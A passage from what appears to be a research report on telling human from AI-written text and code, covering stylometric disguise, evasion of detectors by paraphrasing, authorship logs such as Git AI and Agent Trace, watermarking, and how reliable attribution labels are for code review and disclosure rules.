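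Programmers can forge style too. In *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018) ran two studies with C and C++ programmers on how someone might copy another author's style, either to hide their own identity or to shift the blame. They found that a non-expert could defeat a classifier that attributes source code. In a shared file, the forger would also have the colleague's code to copy from.

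### Whether disguise gives itself away

A reviewer who can't identify a disguised author may still notice the disguise. Peersman and colleagues describe a test in which software correctly classified five of six deceptive documents and 22 of 28 honest ones. Six of the 11 documents it labelled deceptive were therefore honest.

Unmasking is a technique for detecting disguise that affects only a few features of a text. It trains a classifier to tell two texts apart, removes the features that helped most, and repeats. If different people wrote the texts, accuracy declines slowly because many small differences remain, but if one person wrote both and someone altered one of them, accuracy drops steeply once the altered features are gone. Unmasking detected an attempt to disguise the authorship of the Federalist Papers, a set of 18th-century political essays. It needs enough text to train many classifiers,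 so it can't be used on a single paragraph.

*A Girl Has A Name* (Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2020) tested whether software could recognise the output of three automatic disguise tools. The tools tended to make text less smooth, meaning that more of its words were improbable according to a language model. The researchers used BERT and GPT-2 to measure each word's probability or rank, and trained classifiers on the results. They evaluated the classifiers on all the altered texts, then only on those that had misled an attribution method.

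| Texts to recognise | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly writing, all altered texts | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Scholarly writing, successful disguises only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Blog posts, all altered texts | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Blog posts, successful disguises only | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The average F1 is 0.87. On both collections, the disguises that worked were easier to recognise, presumably because they had changed the text more.

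These are the best results from 160 detector designs, chosen separately for each row, and a reviewer wouldn't know in advance which design to pick. Half the designs had an average F1 of 0.72 or less. Results also varied by tool, with an average error rate on the scholarly texts of 7% for one tool's output and 72% for another's. An older detector, built to detect writing that people had disguised by hand, reached an F1 of only 0.49 on the altered scholarly texts. Gröndahl and Asokan had already doubted that a general detector of disguise was feasible, because different techniques have to be recognised in different ways.

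The figure of 0.87 probably doesn't apply to rewriting by current language models. The tools predate these models, whose fluent rewrites will not have the roughness that the classifiers relied on. If a person asks a model to rewrite their own prose, the result may no longer look like that person's work, but it may well look like a model's. That is little help to a reviewer when the aim is to hide a model's involvement. The question then is whether a second round of machine rewriting can remove the signs of the first.

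### Four levels of AI involvement under attack

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, tested this. They sorted documents into four levels:

- Human: a person wrote the text alone.
- Low AI involvement: a model polished a person's text sentence by sentence.
- High AI involvement: a model reorganised and rephrased a person's text but kept its facts.
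- Fully AI: a model wrote the text from a short opening or summary.

The team started with 600 news articles, 204 introductions to computer science papers and 599 five-sentence stories. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each produced texts at the three AI levels. A detector built on Longformer, a language model that can read long documents, then assigned one level to each document. To try to fool the detector, the team ran the AI-involved texts once or twice through DIPPER, a paraphrasing program whose output can evade detectors. Each paraphrased text kept its original label.

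The table shows the percentage of news texts that the detector placed at the correct level. "Ordinary" training used no rewritten texts, and "hardened" training added texts that DIPPER had rewritten once.

| Test texts | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, hardened | Claude, ordinary | Claude, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98 | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| Unaltered, plus texts rewritten once | 77 | 95 | 68 | 95 |
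| The same, plus texts rewritten twice | 67 | 93 | 54 | 93 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.1 | 62 | 87 | 49 | 81 |

The second and third rows understate how much rewriting lowers accuracy because they include unaltered texts. Without those, accuracy is about 49% on GPT-4o's texts after one rewriting and 29% on Claude's. Hardened training raises both to around 90%.

The last row matters most for a reviewer, who can't know which program a writer used. Neither detector was trained on texts rewritten by GPT-5.1. The scores for each level imply that the ordinary detector for Claude's texts labelled nearly all the rewritten texts with low or high AI involvement as human. After hardened training, the detector could again tell almost perfectly whether a model was involved (an F1 of 0.98 for human texts), but it was much less able to tell how much (0.59 for low involvement and 0.70 for high).

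The results were also less favourable outside news. On GPT-5.1's rewrites of stories, hardened training raised the Claude detector's accuracy from 74% to 82%, but the GPT-4o detector's only from 63% to 65%. On academic introductions, it raised the Claude detector's accuracy from 50% to 73% but lowered the GPT-4o detector's from 75% to 63%.

That GPT-4o detector also became more likely to mislabel human writing as AI-involved. The reported scores imply that its error rate on human introductions rose from about 29% to about 55%, although the test set contained only about 50 of them. The rate rose less when training also included twice-rewritten texts. Still, a team that hardens a detector against disguise should measure its false positives again afterwards.

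Zhao and colleagues also looked at how a detector grouped the texts internally when it was trained to treat each kind of rewriting as a separate class. DIPPER's output formed its own groups, separate from human writing. So a paraphraser built on a language model can leave regularities too, although the team didn't report how reliably these reveal disguise, and DIPPER dates from 2023.

All these verdicts concern whole documents. The main evidence on disguised passages within a mixed text is still the *DAMASHA* test, where even simple alterations made the detector miss more of the AI passages.

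### What a verdict is worth when the author may be misleading

Ordinary editing also causes detectors to miss a model's text, but the editor stops when the text reads well, regardless of how a detector would classify it. Researchers can therefore measure error rates on similar edited texts and expect roughly the same rates on the next one. A writer who wants to deceive, and who can run the same detector, can keep editing until it gives the result they want, so recall measured on cooperative writers is of little use in predicting how often the detector will catch that writer.

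As a hypothetical example, suppose the model wrote a fifth of the segments, as in the payments file, and a detector flags 90% of the model's segments and 10% of the person's. If the detector labels a segment human, the probability that the model wrote it falls from 20% to about 3%. If disguise means the detector flags only 20% of the model's segments, the same label lowers the probability only to about 18%, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from it.

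Disguise also makes a flag less reliable. The share of flagged segments that are the model's drops from about 69% to a third, because the detector misses most of the model's segments but still flags a tenth of the human ones. If many people disguise their use of a model, a larger share of the accusations will be against people who hid nothing.

When the author has a reason to mislead, an attribution method can show that a segment resembles a model's writing, or perhaps the output of a known rewriting tool. That can justify asking the author about it. But a model may still have written a segment that shows no resemblance, and a person may have copied the model's style to cast blame. Brennan and colleagues advise against relying on stylometry in sensitive cases that demand a high degree of certainty, unless the chance of a modified style is negligible. A reviewer checking a denial of AI use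 can seldom assume the chance is that small. Records made during the writing don't depend on style, though people can falsify those too.

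## Records kept while the work is written

Software can log which text came from a model while someone is writing, so nobody has to infer it from style afterwards. Without such a log, even researchers rely on detectors. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, ran detectors over eight software projects and found that the share of code classified as model-written fell between 2021 and 2025. That decline is hard to believe, because large numbers of developers took up AI tools in those years. The team calls the results a proxy because it had no ground truth.

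Authors can need a log as much as reviewers do. Programmers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble telling AI code from their own with existing tools, and one found it "annoying" when a model's code was mixed in with uncommitted lines. Knowing which code came from a model also changes how people review it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study of 28 developers who were poor at recognising machine-generated code without help. When told that code was generated, they searched and checked more, and repaired it better.

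### What version control keeps

Git, the most common version-control system, stores an author, a date and a message with every commit. Its blame command finds the last commit that changed a line, but Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that this doesn't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change. *AgenTag* (2026) says the account that submitted a change isn't a reliable way to tell either.

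A commit message can end with a trailer, a standard line such as `Co-Authored-By:` followed by the assistant's name. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) reports that some coding tools add one automatically. A trailer is fairly good evidence that an assistant took part, but it covers the whole commit. If a programmer adds a 200-line payments file in a single commit, the trailer is the same whether the model wrote 40 of the lines or all of them.

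A missing AI co-author trailer is weak evidence that a commit was made without AI. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) checked 23,065 commits by students in a prototyping course and found no such trailer in any of three yearly cohorts. Students who mentioned AI did so in prose. Professional projects disclose little more. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched commit trailers and the text of pull requests, and found a disclosure on 0.43% of pull requests from 2026 in the median quantum-computing project and 4.56% in the median mainstream scientific one. All eight mainstream projects ask for disclosure and only three of the eleven quantum projects do, so the difference may be due more to disclosure policies than to AI use. One person can also account for most of a project's disclosures. In one project, half of the commits from 2026 carried a disclosure,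 and one maintainer had made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

These rates measure disclosure. Undeclared use is harder to measure because nobody knows the true total. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) comes closest, having examined 200 pull requests that a large dataset treated as human work. In 5.5% of them (confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%), the pull request itself showed that an AI tool had written the code or the description. The real figure is probably higher, since an assistant used only on someone's own machine leaves no trace in the pull request.

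Some authors leave the trailer out because a project tells them to. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among projects with rules for commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. Contributors to the Python library Requests may use a model but are asked to remove its co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line", according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026).

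### Logs that tie lines to a session

Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, records authorship line by line. Just before a coding agent edits a file, the tool takes a checkpoint and labels any changes since the previous one as human. Just after the edit, it takes another and labels the new changes as AI. When the programmer commits, the tool condenses the checkpoints into a list of line ranges, each linked to an agent session, and saves the list as a git note, which is text that Git stores alongside a commit. To look up a line later, the tool uses git blame to find the commit that last changed it, then reads that commit's note.

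Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard that would let different tools share such records. Each record gives a file, a range of lines, the type of contributor ("human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown") and, optionally, a link to the conversation with the model. Cognition (2026), which makes coding agents and backs the standard, argues that Git stores only line differences because developers in 2005 emailed patches to one another and had to keep them small.

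The linked conversation may be more useful to a reviewer than the label. It can show whether the programmer asked for the rounding in `monthly_total` or the model added it unprompted, which a label on the finished line can't show. The reviewer should read the conversation itself rather than an AI-written summary. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) found that such summaries of session logs shortened or obscured what the agent had decided.

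Logs can also record authorship in units smaller than a line. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) draws on a system that records the origin of each byte as code is written, then computes the AI share of each line. Suppose a model turns `total += p.amount` into `total += round(p.amount, 2)` by inserting the missing characters. Not counting spaces, the model wrote 9 of the 24 characters, so the line's AI share is 0.375, whereas the entire line would count as AI under Xu's rule.

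Git AI's *Changelog* describes failures in these logs but gives no error rate. Copilot's command-line tool, Codex Desktop and Cursor each renamed or added editing tools, and each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until an update. In other cases, lines between two AI edits were attributed to the human author, and some teams lost attribution under heavy load. Missed edits are probably labelled human, because the next checkpoint gives that label to every change it can't trace to an agent.

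### One function in four steps

Suppose a model writes all six lines of `monthly_total`, and the programmer accepts and commits them. The programmer then renames the function to `total_for_month` and commits, then cuts and pastes it into a new file and commits again. Finally, a colleague squashes the three commits into one on the project's main branch. The table lists what each record would show about the function after each step.

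| Step | Blame | Trailer | Agent Trace | Git AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Programmer, all six lines | An assistant helped with the commit | A model session, all six lines | AI, all six lines |
| Renamed | Programmer, with a newer commit for the first line | Still only on the first commit | The session for five lines | AI for five lines, human for the first |
| Moved | Programmer, with the newest commit for all six | Still only on the first commit | No session, unless a tool carries it over | Possibly human for all six |
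| Squashed | Author of the combined commit | An assistant helped somewhere in the combined work, if the colleague keeps the trailer | Depends on the tool | The previous labels, if the tool handles the merge |

Renaming changes one line, and the model still chose nearly everything on it. *Tracybot* (2026), an extension for the VS Code editor, tries to keep the agent's label in such cases. It compares each changed block with its earlier version and leaves the label alone if their similarity exceeds 0.75. The similarity measure, BLEU, combines the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-token sequences in the new version that also occur in the old one. If the block is only the function's first line, and every name and punctuation mark is a token, then

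$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{7}{8} \times \frac{5}{7} \times \frac{4}{6} \times \frac{3}{5}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.71$$

That is just under the threshold, so this simple renaming would change the line's label to human. The same change inside a longer block would leave the agent's label in place. Users can adjust the threshold, but a lower one would also keep the agent's label on lines that a person had substantially rewritten.

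Agent Trace offers an optional content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text of a range, which a tool can search for when code moves. But the hash covers the range as the model wrote it, and changing a single character changes the hash, so the renaming has already broken the match. The hash would have worked if the programmer had moved the function first. Git AI's documentation from October 2025 warned that copied and pasted code loses its attribution and that automatic formatters may cause AI lines to be attributed to a human. The current documentation still lists `git mv`, Git's command for moving a file, as a known gap. Blame has an option to trace moved lines back to their old file, but it identifies only the person who committed them there.

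Squashing causes trouble because notes and traces refer to commits by their identifiers, and the combined commit has a new one. When a developer squashes commits on their own machine, Git AI merges the old notes into a new note. The 2025 version couldn't do this by itself when the squash was made on a hosting site's web page. Several teams later found that squash merges had dropped or misattributed their notes, and in June 2026 Git AI (2026) released a fix to keep notes on the right commits. Cursor leaves it to whoever builds a tool on the standard to handle merges and rebases, which also rewrite commits.

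### Platforms that log the writing of prose

*HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that does something similar for documents. A teacher or editor first decides whether the built-in AI assistant may do nothing, polish selected text, answer questions in a chat, or do everything. The writer then works in the platform's text editor, which logs typing, deletions, pastes, each use of the assistant, and each time the writer leaves the window and comes back. At the end, the platform issues a certificate with totals for typed, pasted and AI-assisted text, a replay of the writing, and a digital signature that lets readers check whether anyone has since altered the signed fields.

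If the analyst had written the report there, an editor could replay the draft and see the unsupported claim appear when the model rewrote one paragraph. The replay would also show any deleted qualifications, and whether a person wrote the draft and a model polished it, or the reverse.

Results depend on whether a product uses its log of the writing or guesses from the text. In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues generated text with the AI assistant inside GPTZero's extension for Google Docs. The extension's separate detector rated that text as human-written.

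A log of typing is only useful if a person did the typing, and some agents can now operate an editor on their own, so Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier on typing rhythm and editing behaviour. They tested it on 17 sessions by people and 20 by an agent running on GPT-5.5. In some sessions, they told the agent to behave like a human. The classifier caught 17 of the agent's 20 sessions and wrongly flagged none of the people. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same logs, caught 18 and wrongly flagged one person. The samples are too small to establish a low false-positive rate, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one person in ten would still clear all 17 about one time in six.

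### A paragraph from an outside chatbot

Suppose the analyst opens a chatbot in another browser tab, asks for a paragraph on travel costs and pastes the answer into the report. A document's revision history would show that the analyst added the paragraph all at once. If the analyst kept the report in a repository with Git AI installed, Git AI would count the paragraph as human because no agent had signalled an edit.

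Humanly would log that the analyst left the window, returned and pasted text, and it can flag text from an untracked source. But it can't identify the website or program the analyst visited, so a paragraph from the analyst's own notes could produce the same entries. An editor could reasonably ask where the text came from, and the analyst could answer by sharing the chatbot conversation history.

A writer who retypes a chatbot's text leaves no paste in the record, and the typing classifier doesn't help because a person really is typing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a writer could also dictate the text or route it through another device. Blocking pastes, which the platform allows, would stop careless writers but might teach others to retype.

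### Marks in the words themselves

A watermark could survive pasting and retyping, because it lies in the choice of words. In the best-known scheme, which Ji and colleagues describe, the model's software uses the tokens just before each new token to sort the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens at the ordinary rate, so a passage with unusually many of them probably came from the model.

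A surplus of green tokens only becomes clear in a long enough passage. Suppose half of all tokens are green at each step and the watermark raises the share in the model's text to 75%. The table applies coin-toss probabilities to these invented rates and uses a cutoff that wrongly flags roughly 1% of human passages.

| Tokens in the passage | Green tokens needed for a flag | Human passages flagged | Watermarked passages caught |
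|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 24% |
| 25 | 19 | 0.7% | 56% |
| 50 | 34 | 0.8% | 90% |

So a watermark of this strength would work well on a paragraph but miss three-quarters of ten-token lines. Detection would probably be worse for code than the table suggests. After `for p in`, for example, the program's logic leaves few sensible tokens to choose from, so a slight boost to the green ones has little effect on which token the model picks.

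Editing weakens the watermark quickly. Suppose a person replaces 10 of a passage's 50 tokens, no two of them adjacent. If each list depends on the preceding token, a replacement also scrambles the list for the token after it, so 20 positions now carry no signal. The chance of detecting the passage falls from 90% to about 38%. A later scheme is more robust because it uses one fixed pair of lists throughout, so the same edits would lower the chance only to about 68%. Heavier rewriting can remove most of the signal. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated automatic paraphrasing defeated both watermark detection and other detectors.

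Bevendorff and colleagues added a watermarking task to PAN in 2026. Participants' programs embed a mark in an existing text, the organisers alter the text in ways the participants don't know in advance, and the programs then check whether the mark is still there. Scores depend on how inconspicuous the mark is and how well it survives. The overview describes this design but predates any results. The task tests whether a program can detect a mark in a text, so even a high score wouldn't show that it could identify which sentences carry the mark. Programs of this kind can also mark human writing, so a mark can show who processed a text without showing that a model wrote it.

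Bevendorff and colleagues report that many AI companies now watermark their models' output, but Ji and colleagues note that reviewers can use this method only if the model's owner chooses to embed a mark. The analyst could use a model whose owner doesn't. The two teams differ on how promising watermarking is, since Ji and colleagues cite a finding that it made models' answers less coherent and less deep.

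### What authors declare and remember

The analyst could say which paragraph came from the chatbot. An author's statement can cover things that no log contains, such as an argument the author took from a conversation and wrote up by hand. In practice, most statements are vague. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits and found that developers often mention AI tools but rarely state that the AI wrote part of the code. Explicit statements attracted only slightly more scrutiny, so the penalty for disclosure seems small, at least in open-source projects.

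Many developers don't disclose their use of AI. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, searched a sample of more than 200,000 repositories and found 1,292 explicit admissions of AI use across 156 of them. When projects do ask for disclosure, the categories can be broad. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes one project that has contributors label each pull request as fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. A reviewer who sees "mostly AI-generated" can expect some human-written lines but can't tell from the label which ones they are.

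Honest authors may also misremember which parts of their work involved AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people generate ideas and elaborate on them in writing, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they asked participants which ideas and texts had involved AI. People who had used AI were less likely to get the source right, and accuracy fell most when AI had helped with only the idea or only the elaboration. This matters because editors depend most on authors' accounts when the work is mixed. Many manuscripts are also submitted months after drafting, a much longer gap than the week tested. Authors would do better to note their AI use on the day than to try to recall it later for a form.

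### Surveillance and tampering

Logs detailed enough to settle a question about one paragraph will also contain much that is irrelevant to it. Humanly records false starts, pauses and every time the writer leaves the window. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 writers and 30 people who read the certificates. The readers rated the certificates' fairness and trustworthiness at 4.36 out of 5 on average. The writers' average, which covered accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety about recording, was 3.73, and some were uneasy about how much detail was recorded. The team warns against using the platform for general monitoring or treating a certificate as an automatic verdict of misconduct.

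Git AI advertises that it uses no keyloggers, but it links lines of code to full sessions with an agent, and its paid platform gives team leads dashboards of their team's AI use. Only the person who created a raw transcript can see it. This protects the programmer, but a reviewer may see a line's label and be unable to read the conversation that would explain it.

A programmer who wants to mislead can leave out a trailer, or add one to shift blame onto a tool. Git notes are stored outside the commit, so anyone with the right access can rewrite or delete one without changing the commit's identifier. The Git AI project says it assumes engineers aren't hiding their AI use, and it recommends detection for adversarial settings such as undeclared AI in student papers. Humanly's signature protects better against later changes, but because anyone can host the software, a reader needs to know whose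 server signed the certificate. A company that expects to rely on its logs in a dispute would have to keep a copy that the people being logged can't edit.

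## When attribution is reliable enough for a review process

A company with tamper-proof logs would still have to decide what its reviewers should do with the labels. Most reviewers have no such logs and would be acting on a detector's output or an author's word. Relying on segment-level attribution makes sense only if four things are true:

- Who wrote a segment predicts something a reviewer should act on, such as a defect.
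- The labels are accurate enough for that purpose.
- Reviewers use the labels well.
- Authors don't change their behaviour in ways that make the labels wrong.

### Whether model-written code has more defects

In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues recorded, model-written code had 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line. If that ratio were consistent, knowing which code the model wrote would be an excellent guide to what to review, but other comparisons give very different results.

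*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared human functions from more than 34,000 open-source repositories with versions that three AI assistants wrote from the functions' descriptions, for a total of 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C. Scanning software found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the models' Python and Java than in people's. In C, people's code had more of the severe memory errors. In an earlier version of the study, by Cotroneo and colleagues, the models had on average about 5,000 more vulnerable samples each than people did in Python, and 18,000 more in Java.

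These functions were raw output that no programmer had checked. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied code that developers had kept. They searched for comments crediting an AI tool and identified the function or file each comment referred to. They then matched that code with human code of similar size, written in the same repository before its first visible use of AI. The AI code triggered 10.04 security and quality alerts per 1,000 lines, compared with 13.56 for the human code. High-risk alerts were about equally common, at 0.51 and 0.52.

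The two studies contradict each other on severe problems in all three languages they share. In Mao and colleagues' data, the models' code had fewer high-risk alerts than people's in Python and Java, and more in C. The studies used different scanners, which may explain part of the disagreement. Developers may also have fixed or rejected the models' worst code before committing it. Mao and colleagues' sample has its own bias, because people who credit a tool in a comment may be more careful than those who don't. Of the 100 functions they checked by hand, 13 were not clear cases of AI code, which would make any difference between the models' code and people's harder to see.

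Mao and colleagues found that files with AI code needed more follow-up edits over 90 days and were slightly more likely to need a fix. But two studies that worked backwards from bug fixes found no sign that agents cause more bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced fixes to the commits that introduced the faulty lines, and found that such commits made up a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined more than 60 million bug fixes by people and found that the previous change to the same file came from an agent less often than agents' share of the project's commits would predict. Neither result shows that agents write safer code, because people may give them easier tasks.

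"AI" may also be too broad a category. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests by five agents and by people working in the same repositories. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people. An organisation that wants to use origin as a warning sign would need to measure defect rates in its own code for each tool its programmers use.

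### How often a flag is right

Let $\pi$ be the share of lines that the model wrote, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. The detector's precision is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Xu measured a false-positive rate of 17.33% on older code. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 28 of the 160 human lines in the payments file. If it also caught half of the model's 40 lines, it would flag about 48 lines in total, and about 42% of those would be the model's.

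A stricter cutoff might wrongly flag only 1% of the human lines but catch only about a tenth of the model's, as Xu's detector did on HybridCodeAuthorship. In this file, it would catch four of the model's 40 lines. The table shows average results for this file and for one of the same length in which the model wrote 90% of the lines.

| Model's lines | False-positive rate | Model's lines flagged | Human lines flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged lines that are human |
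|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 17.33% | 20 | 28 | 42% | 87% |
| 40 of 200 | 1% | 4 | 1.6 | 71% | 81% |
| 180 of 200 | 17.33% | 90 | 3.5 | 96% | 16% |
| 180 of 200 | 1% | 18 | 0.2 | 99% | 11% |

In the payments file, 80% of the lines are human, and a line left unflagged at the strict cutoff is barely more likely than that to be human. The figures for the looser cutoff are better but probably optimistic. On files where a model had filled gaps, Xu's detector caught 55% of the AI lines and wrongly flagged 27% of the human ones. At those rates, only 34% of the flags in the payments file would be correct.

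A detector would need a false-positive rate of about 2% to catch 80% of the model's lines and be right about 90% of the lines it flags. No published line-level detector comes close to that on scattered lines.

Whether 42% precision is useful depends on how risky the model's lines are compared with the human's. Suppose the model's lines have 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line. The model's 40 lines would then contain 49% of the expected vulnerabilities, so perfect labels would save a reviewer a lot of work. The 48 flagged lines would contain about 33%, compared with 24% for 48 lines picked at random. If the ratio of alerts in Mao and colleagues' study applied instead, the flagged lines would contain about 22%, and the reviewer would do slightly better by picking lines at random.

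### When the model wrote nearly everything

In the file that is 90% model-written, nearly all the flags are right, but labeling every line "AI" would also be right 90% of the time. A reviewer would learn more from knowing which lines a person wrote or checked, which might include a correction to the model's logic or a business rule that only the programmer knew.

The detector doesn't help much with this. At the looser cutoff, it leaves about 107 lines unflagged, and the person wrote only 16 or 17 of them. A reviewer who assumed a person wrote the unflagged lines would be wrong on roughly five out of six.

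Finding the lines that a person checked is harder still. If a programmer reads a model's line, checks its logic and leaves it alone, the text is the same as if nobody had read it. An editing log wouldn't show the difference either, because it records only changes. The reviewer would have to ask the programmer, or look for indirect evidence such as a test written for that line.

Many of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues recorded were already like this. As such sessions become more common, labels for the model's lines will single out less of a typical file.

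### What reviewers do with a label

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested how labelling individual code segments as AI-written affects review. In the study, 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some segments, as short as two lines, to a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt it had supposedly received. Each segment was labelled for some participants and not for others, so any difference in how they reviewed it came from the label.

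Participants looked longer at labeled segments. They spent about five seconds (a third) longer on one six-line segment and 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line segment, but the difference was negligible for very short or simple code. The length of their eye movements didn't change, which suggests that they scanned the code in the same detail. Several still believed they had reviewed labeled code more thoroughly.

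The label also led 12 of the 32 participants to judge the code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic, so the same correct label could lead two reviewers to check different things. Fourteen participants used the prompt, which a detector can't provide, either to check whether the code did what the programmer had asked or to understand its purpose.

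Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found, so the study shows that labels attract attention but not whether they improve reviews. The laboratory study described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is more encouraging, since developers who knew that code was generated repaired it better. The label in that study was accurate, though, whereas more than half of the lines flagged in the payments file at the looser cutoff are the programmer's. Any extra time reviewers spend on those lines leaves less for the rest.

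Labels could also make reviews less fair. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned statements about whether the author had used AI and was junior or senior. The AI statement had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they believed a junior colleague had written it.

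Butler and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies that found a penalty for using AI. In one, at a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, but the penalty came entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Nearly all the Microsoft engineers used AI. Some may also have overlooked the AI statement in the short commit message. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the statement, and in 7 of 236 on code without it.

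Engineers left no more comments on code they believed AI had helped to write than on other code. This is reassuring about fairness, at least where AI use is routine, but it also suggests that labeling code as AI-assisted wouldn't make reviews more careful.

### Whether authors keep writing the same way

Once a label has consequences, authors have a reason to avoid it. If flagged lines take longer to get through review, even an honest programmer may tell an agent to leave out comments, which provide many of the clearest signs of AI code. Someone who wants to deceive a reviewer can do much more to disguise the model's work, so the error rates in the payments example apply only to authors who aren't trying to influence the labels.

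If reviewers give disclosed AI work lower ratings or leave it until last, fewer authors will disclose their use of AI, and the absence of a disclosure will be weaker evidence that a person did the work.

### What different uses need

Choosing what to read first requires the least accuracy, because a wrong flag wastes only some reading time. The flags still help only if flagged lines contain more problems than other lines, and the payments example shows how small that difference can be. A reviewer with an hour to spare would probably do better to start with code that handles money or outside input, or that no test covers. Scores for whole files are more reliable than scores for lines, so they may help a team choose which files to open first.

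Estimating the AI share of a codebase doesn't require correct labels for particular lines. If a detector flags a share $F$ of all lines, the estimated AI share is

$$\pi = \frac{F - f}{r - f}$$

For the payments file, the looser cutoff flags 23.9% of the lines, and the formula recovers the true share of 20%. Over a large codebase, chance errors nearly cancel out, but an error in $f$ or $r$ remains however much code the detector processes. If a company assumes a false-positive rate of 17.33%, but the rate in its own code is 24%, as it was in Xu's files where a model had continued a person's code, the estimate rises from 20% to 36%.

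The strict cutoff is even more sensitive because $r$ and $f$ are so close. If the true false-positive rate is 2% instead of 1%, the estimate rises from 20% to 29%. A company should therefore measure both rates on its own code, or count the lines directly if it has logs from its coding tools.

Auditors who check disclosures will read many works by people who did nothing wrong. At a 1% false-positive rate per line, a file of 160 human lines has about an 80% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. Errors probably cluster, which would lower the chance somewhat. An auditor who treated any flag as evidence of undisclosed AI use would question most people who write such files. A cutoff for the whole file avoids this problem, and exceeding it is a reason to ask the author. A journal or company that only wants to know how common undisclosed use is needs only a random sample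 and the same correction.

Penalising a person requires far stronger evidence than any detector provides for single lines. Even with the strict cutoff, about three in ten flagged lines in the payments file are the programmer's own. The detector also misses 36 of the model's lines, so authors who had done the same thing could be treated very differently depending on which of their lines were flagged. The detector's score could justify opening an inquiry, but a fair decision would require a session log, an admission or something comparable, and the person would need a chance to answer.

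Reconstructing a failure usually depends on a few lines of code. A flag on the faulty line raises the probability that the model wrote it from 20% to 42%, so the person is still the more likely author. An investigator also needs to know when the fault appeared, what the programmer asked for and who approved the change. Finding this out requires version history and session records, and it may matter more than who wrote the line.

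### Rules that depend on knowing who wrote what

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, should say which tools they used and which portions of the content those tools affected, according to the kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*. They should also expect extra scrutiny "in proportion to how much of it was generated". The guidelines exempt spelling fixes, common boilerplate, variable renaming and automatic formatting, so contributors need not report most of the segments whose origin is hardest to determine.

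*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that prompting, hand editing and checking are often so intertwined that reviewers can't easily tell AI assistance from AI authorship. The kernel's rule therefore depends on contributors telling the truth. But maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, may give generated work lower priority, so a contributor who wants a quick review has a reason not to disclose it. One maintainer argued in the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* that the kernel project can't enforce disclosure, because people can deny using a model and "there is no definite proof".

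The kernel project also used to ask for an `Assisted-by` tag on patches written with a model. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a proposal to reduce the tag to "LLM", without the model's name, and noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the maintainers decided in October 2026 to drop the requirement. The kernel's current *AI Coding Assistants* documentation makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for the contribution as a whole.

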